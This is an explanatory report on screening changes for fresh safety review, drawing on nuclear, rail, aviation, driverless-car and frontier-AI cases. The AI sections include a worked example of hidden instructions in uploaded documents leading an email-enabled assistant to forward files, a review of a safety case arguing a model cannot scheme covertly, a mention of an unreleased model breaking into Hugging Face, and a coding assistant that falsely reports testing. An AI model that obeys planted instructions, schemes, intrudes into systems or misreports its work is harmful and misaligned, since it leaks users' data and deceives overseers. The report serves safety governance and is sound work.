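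On January 31, 2012, a tube in Unit 3 began to leak after less than a year of operation, and operators shut the reactor down. Very little radioactive material escaped, and nobody was hurt. But inspectors found heavy wear where tubes had rubbed against each other, and eight tubes failed pressure tests. Unit 2, already shut down for refueling, had a much milder form of the same problem.

The NRC sent a special inspection team, which reported in July 2012. It traced the wear mainly to Mitsubishi's computer model of the flow inside the generators. The model had underestimated the speed of the steam and water by a factor of three or four, so the designers had not given the tubes enough support against vibration. The team also found that Edison had reviewed the major design changes appropriately under 50.59, given how the safety analysis report described the old generators. It did not resolve whether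 Edison had changed some calculation methods in a way that required approval under the eighth criterion.

Edison proposed in October 2012 to restart Unit 2 at 70% power for five months. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, argued that this amounted to changing the license and that the public had a right to a hearing. An NRC licensing board agreed in May 2013. On June 7, Edison announced that it would close both reactors permanently, citing uncertainty about whether or when Unit 2 could restart. The NRC's commissioners later vacated the board's ruling because the closure had made it moot.

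In December 2013, after the closure, the NRC issued Edison a violation of low to moderate safety significance for failing to verify that the Unit 3 design was adequate. In October 2014 the agency's inspector general reported that NRC inspectors had looked at Edison's 50.59 evaluation in 2009 and missed an opportunity to find weaknesses in it. The NRC then reviewed what it had learned from the case, but kept the 50.59 rule.

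### The screening decision and the design error

The faulty flow model caused the leak. If Edison had asked for approval and the NRC had granted it without finding the error, the same tubes would still have worn out.

The screening decision removed one chance to find the error, though it is uncertain whether a license review would have found it. A review would have brought in more NRC specialists, who could have run an independent flow calculation, as the agency did after the leak. But they might have trusted Mitsubishi's model and checked only whether its results met the usual limits. The inspectors who examined Edison's paperwork in 2009 did not find the problem.

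Even a small chance of preventing the failure would have been valuable. A 2014 settlement over who should pay for the shutdown covered about $4.7 billion in costs. If a new design of this kind has a 1% chance of such a failure, and a license review has a 10% chance of preventing it, then under the cost rule a review would have been worth doing if it cost less than 0.01 × 0.1 × $4.7 billion, or $4.7 million. Edison planned the project years in advance, which would have limited the delay from a review. Both probabilities are guesses, and anyone choosing them after the event will be tempted to set them too high.

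The wish to avoid approval may also have influenced the design. According to Mitsubishi's analysis of the causes, released in 2013, its engineers had noticed an unusually high proportion of steam in part of the generator. They considered several changes to reduce it but rejected them all. One difficulty they listed was that such changes could make the design harder to justify under 50.59. It is not clear that any of the changes would have prevented the wear, and there were other objections. But the analysis is evidence that a screening rule can discourage a safety improvement, because an improvement makes the new version less like the old one.

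The screening dispute had a more direct effect on the closure. Edison stopped the reactors because of the damaged tubes, but the argument over whether a restart needed a license amendment added to the expected delay. Even with an approved design, Edison would have had to fix the generators, but it might have faced less doubt about what its license allowed.

San Onofre suggests that a change can pass a careful comparison with the old safety analysis and still contain a serious new flaw. The eight criteria focused on whether the new generators would perform the functions described in the old report. The danger came from how steam moved between the tubes, which that report gave little reason to examine. The case is weak evidence that Edison misapplied the criteria, because the NRC's own team largely accepted Edison's reasoning.

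### A proposal to rely more on numbers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now wants to give operators more freedom under 50.59. Its July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, contains two changes to the rule. The public had until August 31 to comment, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman expected the commissioners to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

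The first change would let an operator use calculated risk to show that an increase in likelihood is minimal under the first two criteria. The main figures would be the expected frequencies of reactor core damage and of a large, early release of radioactive material. The risk model would have to cover the operator's proposed change fully, and the NRC would have to have accepted the model in an earlier application. The operator would also have to maintain safety margins and backup protections.

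Numbers would make "minimal" easier to check, but they can't account for a danger that the model leaves out. At San Onofre, a risk calculation would probably have used the industry's usual rate of tube failures and shown almost no increase in risk. A calculation for a digital upgrade would have the same problem unless the model included failures of shared software.

The second change concerns the eighth criterion, which the inspection team left open at San Onofre. An operator could change certain methods of calculation without approval if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had already approved its program for testing them. The NRC would then examine how an operator checks its models instead of reviewing each new model. This might work better than the present rule if the program compared predictions with measurements from real equipment, because a flow model that was wrong by a factor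 of three should fail such a test. If the program was weak, the NRC would have given up its chance to catch such an error.

### Who decides and who checks

| | European railways | American nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides first | The proposer | The plant operator |
| Basis for the decision | Expert judgment on six criteria | Eight criteria applied to a written safety analysis |
| Result of a positive verdict | Independent assessment, after which the proposer decides | The NRC must approve the change |
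| Who can challenge a negative verdict | The national safety authority, but in Britain not the assessor | The NRC |
| What the regulator receives | In Britain, an annual summary of decisions on significance | A summary of every evaluation at least every two years |

In both industries, the company making a change is the first to judge whether it is significant, though it has the most to gain from a quick answer. The main difference is that a nuclear operator must describe its evaluation of each change it clears to an agency that can send inspectors to read the full version. The agency may learn of the change up to two years late, and its inspectors may miss a flaw, but they have a record of every cleared change to question.

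The railway system's independent assessor is poorly placed to catch significant changes that a proposer has wrongly judged not significant. The Office of Rail and Road explains that the assessor can examine how the proposer managed a significant change but cannot question the proposer's decision about whether a change is significant. Assessors therefore see only the changes that proposers have chosen to show them. National authorities can look at the other changes, but Jovicic found that some did not check at all how companies used the method, and others did not know how companies were controlling the risks of changes the companies had judged not significant.

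Michiels and Spanhoff suggest that a railway could bring in an assessor once a year, or once during the life of its safety certificate, instead of appointing one for each significant change. The company would then pay for the assessor whatever it decided about a particular change, so it would have much less to gain by calling that change insignificant.

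## How can a safety case show which changes need fresh review?

An assessor who visits a railway once a year needs a baseline for judging its changes. Nuclear inspectors have the plant's safety analysis report. Engineers in several other industries write a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given setting.

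A safety case contains claims, evidence, arguments and assumptions. "The train can stop within 800 meters" is a claim, because it is either true or false. The evidence might be a set of braking tests. The argument is the reason those tests are enough, for instance that engineers ran them on wet rails, where braking is worst. An assumption is something accepted without evidence, such as a maximum weight for the train. Small claims support larger ones, up to a top claim that the whole system is safe enough.

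If the railway later wants to run heavier trains, the assumption about weight no longer holds, so the old tests don't support the claim about stopping distance. The railway can see that this claim needs fresh review without debating whether heavier trains are novel.

### Following a change through the argument

Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, turned this idea into a procedure. They worked at the University of York and drew on discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce, where a typical safety case was a long text document. An engineer who changed one part had to work out from the prose which other parts depended on it. Kelly and McDermid proposed drawing the argument as a diagram, with every dependency shown as a line, and then taking five steps:

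1. Notice that something has happened that could make the case wrong.
2. Find the requirement, piece of evidence or assumption that it affects.
3. Follow the lines to every claim that might no longer hold.
4. Choose a repair.
5. Rebuild the argument, starting from the highest damaged claim and working down until everything rests on evidence again.

In the third step, doubt about a piece of evidence spreads upward to the claims that rely on it. A failed assumption can cast doubt on more claims, because the claim it qualifies and all the smaller claims beneath that claim depend on it.

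Kelly and McDermid's main example is a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency and has to respond within 5 seconds. Two separate sources of evidence support the claim that it will: an analysis of the code gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest measured response is 2.4 seconds. Then someone finds a flaw in the analysis tool. The claim based on the analysis fails, but the one based on measurement still holds. The engineers could postpone the repair, but Kelly and McDermid think it is better to repeat the analysis with a corrected tool, because the case is weaker with only one source of support. If the new figure were 2.9 seconds, the engineers would correct that number, and the claims that depend on it would stay the same. Kelly and McDermid compare a margin like this to the crumple zone of a car. The written limit also exposes cumulative change, because it stays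 at 5 seconds however many small delays successive updates add.

The procedure flags more claims than a change affects, so an engineer decides which are safe to ignore. Kelly and McDermid advise recording the reason for each "no-impact" decision, because a wrong one can hide the change's other effects on the safety case.

A safety case can also fail when nobody has changed the product. Kelly and McDermid describe a buzzer in British train cabs that sounds when a train passes a danger signal. If it sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it by reflex. The buzzer would still work, but drivers would no longer respond to it as the safety argument assumed. Similarly, the web pages that exposed Google keys stayed the same, but the assumption that a Maps key opened only harmless services became false.

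### A small case for the document assistant

Before the document assistant could send email, its reviewers might have used three smaller claims to support the top claim, "the assistant is safe enough for summarizing documents that users upload". The figures are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | After the email tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Only people with permission see a customer's documents | Testers failed to open other users' files | The assistant can show text only to the user who uploaded the document | **Broken.** It can send text to anyone |
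| 2. Instructions hidden in a document can do no worse than spoil a summary | 200 documents with planted instructions produced some bad summaries and no other harm | The assistant can only write summaries, and the user reads each one before acting | **Broken.** It can act, and a recipient may read the text first |
| 3. Summaries are accurate enough for a first reading | Lawyers compared 500 summaries with the originals | The model and system prompt are the ones the lawyers tested | **In doubt.** The prompt has a few new lines |

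The product manager may be right that the tool is a standard email connection, but that doesn't determine whether the assistant can now send text to strangers. Two of the three claims no longer hold, so the top claim has lost most of its support and the tool needs a fresh risk review. The third claim needs only a repeat of the lawyers' comparison.

The 200 tests behind claim 2 would probably still pass if the team repeated them in the same setup and looked only at the summaries, even though the claim is now false. Many of the planted instructions may have told the assistant to forward a file, which it had no way of doing during the original tests. The team can find the problem before running any tests by checking the assumption.

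Other changes affect the same safety case differently. A summary layout that no product has used would leave all three assumptions intact. A cheaper model would cast doubt on claim 3 but not on claim 2, because a model without tools can do no more than spoil a summary, even if it is easily fooled. A screener therefore asks which claim no longer holds instead of whether the feature is new, and a colleague who disagrees with the answer can point to a particular line of the case.

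Kelly and McDermid suggest repairing the case by asking whether the company can weaken the requirement, restrict the conditions of use or find more evidence. The company can also change the design. The makers of the assistant could let it write only to the user's own address, which would restore most of claim 1. They could instead ask the user to confirm each message, but the case would then depend on users reading before they click, which is as doubtful as the assumption about train drivers and the buzzer. Kelly and McDermid treat every repair as another change and trace its effects in the same way.

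### Containing the effects in modules

A diagram for a whole aircraft or a large AI product soon becomes too big to follow by hand. Engineers therefore divide some safety cases into modules, each with a contract that states what the module guarantees to the others and what it needs from them. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) lists such contracts among several methods for finding the parts of a case that a change affects.

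Suppose one module of the assistant's safety case covers access to files. It guarantees that users can open only their own documents, and that guarantee depends on the login system identifying them correctly. If engineers rewrite the file storage, they must recheck that module. As long as its guarantee still holds, the modules on accuracy and hidden instructions can stay as they are.

The email tool would affect more than one module because it breaks the guarantee that text goes only to the user. Every module that depends on that guarantee has to be checked. But if nobody wrote the guarantee down, the file team and the mail team could each truthfully report that their own module was intact, even though the two modules together allowed a leak.

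Teams also like to reuse modules in other products. Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, warn that an assumption may hold in one setting but fail in another. A module that assumes lawyers will check every summary would be unsafe to copy into a product for schoolchildren.

A firm that builds on another company's model would ideally receive a module from the supplier, with guarantees it could rely on. The literature on the most advanced models does not yet offer this. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explicitly leaves out companies that build products on such models.

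### Safety cases for systems that keep changing

Older safety cases assume that the product and the evidence are fairly stable and that people manage the changes. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that AI systems undermine all three assumptions, because prompts, tools and models change often and AI may produce some of the evidence.

In 2024 Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed "dynamic safety cases" for frontier AI, in which software links claims to measurements and alerts people when a claim needs revision. They borrowed partly from automated driving, where UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, calls such measurements safety performance indicators. The makers of the document assistant could claim, for example, that at most 1% of summaries omit an important clause, and check 1,000 summaries a month. If 24 had an omission, the claim would be in doubt,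 whether the cause was the company's own edit or a supplier's unannounced update. But an indicator shows a problem only after users have encountered it, so it can't replace screening before release.

A later paper, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), offers a reusable argument for the claim that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The company shows that it followed its procedure for changes, that safety tests found no statistically significant decline compared with the previous version or a comparable system, and that its indicators are within limits set in advance. The company should also compare each update with the last fully reviewed version, so that small declines don't add up as they did in the FDA example of the scanning software.

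*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) suggests that engineers mark the uncertain parts of an argument when they first write it, so they know where to start when the software changes. Tools can then regenerate the evidence for low-impact claims while people handle the high-stakes ones. For the assistant, the accuracy tests could run automatically after each prompt edit, but a person would review any change that affected where text can go.

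A safety case may need updating because of changes outside the company. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) points out that outsiders may discover new ways around a model's safeguards, or other steps in an attack may become easier.

OpenAI applied the idea to training in its September 2026 guidelines. It wants structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, so nobody has to judge whether the next stretch of training is significant. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, adds that a new finding that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security hole, must immediately trigger a plan to pause all affected runs. Training then waits for the repair, whereas a product team that finds a broken assumption may be tempted to keep the feature running while it decides what to do. The guidelines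 cover training runs, not new product features, and OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal it has not yet reached.

### New software and new streets at Waymo

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, reviewed the risk of each major change before making it. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) lists these changes as new software, an expanded operating domain (the places and conditions in which a car may drive itself), the removal of the human operator and any "other major change". Each time, Waymo asked whether the change would create an unreasonable risk, and weighed the results of all its testing methods together with expert judgment.

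*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes one of those methods. Engineers run a candidate version of the software through simulated scenarios chosen for a particular operating domain. They measure collisions and the risk of serious injury, then compare the totals with acceptance criteria. Before any launch of fully driverless service, they also compare simulated results with test-track runs of the same software.

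The evidence therefore applies to a version of the software in a particular domain. If Waymo takes the same version to a city with more snow, the old results don't support the new claim, even though no code has changed. An AI company could treat a product's users, data and tools as its operating domain. Offering the document assistant to hospitals would then require new evidence, just as a new model would. People could still disagree about what counts as an "other major change", but Waymo has named the most obvious cases in advance.

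### Writing the case to fit the decision

In September 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in midair, and all 14 people aboard died. Engineers had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people responsible had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for some 30 years, and that writing the case had become a paperwork exercise. The review traced the danger to design flaws introduced in three stages: a hot-air duct in about 1969, a cooling system connected to it in about 1979, and permanent refueling equipment in about 1989. A good safety case should have revealed the combined effect of those changes.

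Even when a company writes a safety case after deciding to launch, the written argument gives outsiders specific claims to challenge. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues challenged one such argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. One step in the argument was that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm unless they are extremely good at hiding what they do.

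The reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, and found two counterexamples in which nobody hid anything. In 2024, a faulty configuration update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Each harm came from a single change that had passed through ordinary controls.

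Outside review only partly solves the problem, though. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had not done its job properly either.

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

A reviewer can trace a change through a safety case only if the case states the assumption that the change affects. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether "AI model" in DeepMind's safety case meant the language model alone or also its memory, tools and guardrails. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. If DeepMind gave the model another tool, a reader would not know whether the original argument covered tools.

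A company can reduce this problem by always recording what the system can read, what it can do, who uses it and who checks its output. After an incident, the company can also add any assumption that the case left out. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a case state what observed behavior would invalidate it. This matters especially when the case claims that a system lacks a capability, since developers are often working to build that capability.

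No safety case will cover every harm. If OpenAI had checked the April 2025 update to GPT-4o against a case that had no claim about flattery, it would have found no broken claims. Reviewers still need time to look for harms that the case does not mention.

### The cost of upkeep

Jaradat and Bate warn in *Systematic Maintenance of Safety Cases to Reduce Risk* that safety cases take a lot of time to produce and that seemingly minor changes may affect them greatly. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a literature review, found that companies still maintained them by hand, which was expensive and led to errors. The partly automated methods it examined flagged more elements than a change affected, so engineers had to spend time ruling out false alarms.

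The external review of DeepMind's case took six people about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months, for a single round of comments. At an assumed $20,000 per person-month, that is $80,000. With the loss of $5 million and the 40% chance of prevention from the earlier cost rule, such a review would pay for itself only if the chance of a serious unexamined harm were above

80,000 ÷ (5,000,000 × 0.4) = 4%

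Few ordinary changes are that risky. But checking a change against a dozen written assumptions might take an hour and cost $200. Even if that check prevented the loss only one time in ten, it would be worthwhile above

200 ÷ (5,000,000 × 0.1) = 0.04%

or one change in 2,500. The company must also pay to write the case in the first place, so a page of claims that people keep current is probably a better purchase for most products than a long document that they don't.

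### Weak evidence

A tidy safety case can still rest on poor evidence. Barrett and colleagues judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed. But they judged that the tests only weakly supported the claim the safety argument needed, which was that the model would lack such stealth in real use.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which an AI model replaces one of two officials who score bids for government contracts. Across 200 synthetic bids, inconsistency between the reviewers averaged 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% without it, and they conclude that the new arrangement is no worse. Nobody knew the correct scores, so the test measured agreement rather than accuracy, and two reviewers who share a bias can agree on a wrong score.

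Screening changes can require weaker evidence than deciding whether to launch, because the screener asks only whether a change has removed some of the support for a claim. That is often clear even when the support was modest. Weak evidence is a bigger problem if the original claim was false. If the document assistant already leaks files, a screener who relies on the safety case will keep clearing changes that leave the leak in place.

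Companies can also choose claims that are easier to check. An engineer can read an assistant's settings to confirm that it has no permission to send email, whereas the claim that a model will ignore hidden instructions depends on a sample of tests. A safety case built on the first kind of claim is stronger, and everyone can see when a new permission invalidates it.

### Do safety cases catch changes that checklists miss?

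No published study seems to have measured this. Barrett and colleagues come close. Each reviewer first read DeepMind's safety case without a set method, and the team then used a structured one, which they credit with revealing important concerns. But the same people did both reviews, so some of what they found later may have come from the extra months of work.

A fair test would not be hard to design. Researchers could collect 40 past changes, ten of which had caused harm, and give one group of screeners a checklist and another a safety case for the same product. They would count the harmful changes each group let through, the harmless ones it sent to review, and the hours it spent. The people writing the safety case would have to finish it without knowing about the ten incidents, because otherwise they could include the very assumptions that those changes broke.

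## How is novelty argued away?

A company can have good triggers and an up-to-date safety case and still skip a review, because someone first has to accept that the change meets a trigger or affects the safety case. People who want to launch a product tend to use one of a few arguments for relying on the old review. Each argument is sometimes correct, so a screener can't reject it without considering it.

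### "It extends something we already have"

Boeing's 737 airliner was first certified in 1967. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) counts the 737 MAX as the 12th derivative of that aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the MAX in March 2017 by amending the existing certificate. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

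Under the FAA's changed product rule, a manufacturer that alters a certified aircraft normally has to meet the safety standards in force when it applies for the change. It may use older standards if the FAA finds that the change isn't significant. Even when a change is significant, older standards may apply to parts it doesn't affect, or where a newer standard would add little safety or be impractical to meet. Boeing argued impracticality to avoid part of a newer standard for cockpit alerts on the 737 MAX.

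The FAA must consider each change together with earlier relevant ones. It automatically treats a change as significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold, much as a broken assumption reopens a safety case.

Like its European counterpart, the FAA has a test for "novel or unusual" features and writes special conditions for those that existing standards don't adequately cover. A manufacturer that presents a feature as an extension of an old one gives the FAA less reason to ask whether existing standards cover it.

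The MAX had larger engines, mounted farther forward, which tended to push its nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. An older function, Speed Trim, already moved the stabilizer automatically. Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says* quotes a 2013 Boeing email warning that emphasizing MCAS as a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact". Employees described it as an addition to Speed Trim. According to the committee's report, as quoted by AirInsight, a Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA agreed not to emphasize that MCAS was new. CBS News reported that pilot simulator training could have cost Boeing up to $400 million under its contract with Southwest Airlines alone.

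The description was partly true, since both functions moved the stabilizer. But in 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although a similar system on Boeing's military tanker used two. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and had called the result "catastrophic". Speed Trim's history of safe flights was poor evidence about these risks.

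In October 2019, an international panel convened by the FAA reported that MCAS used the stabilizer in a way the regulations had never accounted for. The panel thought that if the FAA's engineers had known all the details, they would probably have asked for more analysis, which might have exposed the danger.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. FAA administrator Stephen Dickson told lawmakers that the system was "not broken", though Good Morning America reported that he saw room for improvement. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, replied that two crashes of a compliant aircraft showed that the rules were flawed. Evidence from one aircraft can't fully support that conclusion, but compliance is weak evidence of safety when the manufacturer's description influences which questions the regulator asks.

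The FAA required MCAS to use two sensors before letting the MAX fly again, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020). Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification* adds that Boeing came to support simulator training. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers of large airliners to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. The act also directed the FAA to reconsider how it amends certificates. The duty to disclose depends on what a system does, so a manufacturer can't avoid it by calling the system an addition to something older.

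The argument that a feature merely extends an existing one is sound if the old review's reasons still apply. The extension should use equally reliable information, have no more power to do harm and fail in the same ways. The document assistant's email connection does not meet that test, even though calling it "a standard email connection" would lower the assistant's score on GitLab's form from 15 to 11.

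### "It is not a frontier model"

OpenAI usually publishes a safety report, called a system card, with a new model, but it released GPT-4.1 without one in April 2025. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes a spokesperson explaining that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model". *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reports OpenAI's later, fuller defense that GPT-4.1 added no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as sound) or ways of interacting with the model, and that it did not surpass o3, a more capable model.

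Two days after the GPT-4.1 launch, OpenAI published a system card that placed o3 below the High threshold for all three kinds of dangerous capability it tracked. If a stronger model can't give a novice meaningful help with a weapon, a weaker one like GPT-4.1 probably can't either. This is a fairly good argument about severe risks, but a model that is weaker overall may still be better at some things. For example, GPT-4.1 could take in much longer documents than o3.

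The argument is much weaker for behavior, because a less capable model may be more likely to misuse the skills it has. SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse, according to CyberScoop. SplxAI sells such tests, and its result doesn't show that anyone came to harm. But o3's scores could not have shown whether GPT-4.1 was more likely to allow misuse.

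OpenAI's critics objected mainly to the lack of a published report, but a missing report doesn't prove that the company did no testing. The following month OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying users and gave free users a smaller version. Until then only developers could use the models. Calling them "not frontier" did not address the change in who was using them.

xAI used a narrower version of the argument. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that Grok Code Fast 1 scored 71.9% for dishonesty on the MASK benchmark, and that xAI released it a week after publishing its limit of one half. xAI's answer was that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. That would be reasonable if dishonesty did no harm in coding, but a coding assistant that falsely reports that it has tested a program could do a lot.

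A similar dispute became an early test of California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High threshold for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that its framework was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had no definitive test for that ability, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgment of experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

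OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not find the wording ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to cause harm through its own misconduct. But an exemption is more convincing if a company writes it down before it needs it, and OpenAI explained its reading in the report that announced the model, when it already knew which reading would allow the release.

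### "It is only experimental"

On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro under the label "Experimental". In the announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) called it the company's most intelligent model. It had no model card, Google's equivalent of a system card. Critics said this broke promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024 (Fortune, 2025).

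Google replied that it had tested the model before release, and it called the charge of breaking its commitments "inaccurate". On April 16, it published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), 22 days after the launch. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager". Gülen (2025) explains in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that Google publishes full technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. In the later full report, Google (2025) wrote that the model had not reached any capability level at which the company requires extra safeguards.

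Companies have a reason to delay a detailed report on an early version, which may change within weeks and leave the report out of date. Trying a product on a few people is also a good way to find its faults, but a trial is safer only if it limits possible harm, for instance by admitting only a few informed testers, keeping sensitive data out and being easy to stop. Google's label described the company's plans for the model and did not by itself limit who could use it.

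A model may harm outsiders even if nobody outside the company can use it. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was unreleased. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to the break-in, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, regards this as a mistake.

### "The existing tests cover it"

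In May 2025, Google's *Gemini 2.5* announced that the company would take extra time to test Deep Think, a new reasoning mode, because the mode was "defining the frontier". Google acted differently when it updated Deep Think on February 12, 2026. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro model. The previous version of Deep Think, a fairer comparison, scored 45.1% (Doshi, 2025, *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*).

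Google's framework called for a new evaluation after a "material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about one for Deep Think, a spokesperson said that it ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that it had run further tests and that they confirmed the update was safe. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the company still held that its framework had not required these tests.

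A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* called the model the "core intelligence" behind the new Deep Think. The first explanation had therefore pointed to tests of an older model. The confusion may have been honest, since Google describes 3.1 Pro as "based on" 3 Pro, but it shows how much can depend on whether people call something a mode, an update or a model.

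Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation, focused on Deep Think, which found that no critical capability level had been reached. The card also gives a reason for relying on old tests. Google sets an alert threshold below each critical level. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next scheduled tests will reach the critical level. It tests sooner if it detects a significant jump in capability.

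That reasoning is sound if the gap between the thresholds is wider than the progress a company can make between tests. It did not apply to cybersecurity, where Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the alert threshold and Google ran additional tests. For the other risks, the jump on ARC-AGI-2 was a good reason to check whether the gap was still wide enough.

People can also rely on old tests in good faith. Noam Brown of OpenAI, whom thezvi quotes, pointed out that most companies drew up their frameworks around 2023, before models could greatly improve their answers by using more computing power on each question. A test that gives a model a few cents' worth of computing is a poor guide to what someone could do with $1,000. Brown thought testers should measure performance at high spending from the start, in which case releasing Deep Think would probably have added little risk. OpenAI's usual tests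 similarly missed the flattery in the GPT-4o update.

A second SB 53 dispute arose because OpenAI has two frameworks. Its May 2026 framework sets out three risk tiers in several categories, including loss of control over a model. In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish tiers for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and told reporters it was confident it had complied. The Midas Project objected that the older framework does not assess loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

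In the newer document, OpenAI promises to estimate risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It may also have assigned tiers without publishing them. But an assessment under one framework can replace an assessment under another only where both frameworks cover the same risk, and here the missing category was the one the July break-in had made most urgent.

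The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a law that lets companies design their own safety practices and lets government verify their claims. To verify a claim that existing tests are enough, officials would need to see which risks each test covered and which version of the model was tested.

### "Someone has cleared it"

A Deployment Safety Board run jointly by OpenAI and Microsoft was supposed to review new OpenAI models before release. In 2025 Keach Hagey reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that around the end of 2022, chief executive Sam Altman had told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

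More accounts emerged in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Altman had falsely claimed that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Hagey had identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. According to TokenFeed, Murati then checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer at the time, and made sure that the board reviewed the model. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyer, however, contended that Altman had released it without a review.

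Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, testified that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the safety board had evaluated it, NeuronFeed reports. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* calls the India launch one of the red flags that led OpenAI's directors to briefly dismiss Altman in 2023.

OpenAI has disputed the larger story, arguing that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor of Musk's own AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. A law firm that OpenAI's directors hired concluded in 2024 that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety, had caused Altman's dismissal. Musk's claims had failed by June 2026, as Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) notes. The suit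 was about OpenAI's turn toward profit, so its failure doesn't settle what Altman said about the reviews.

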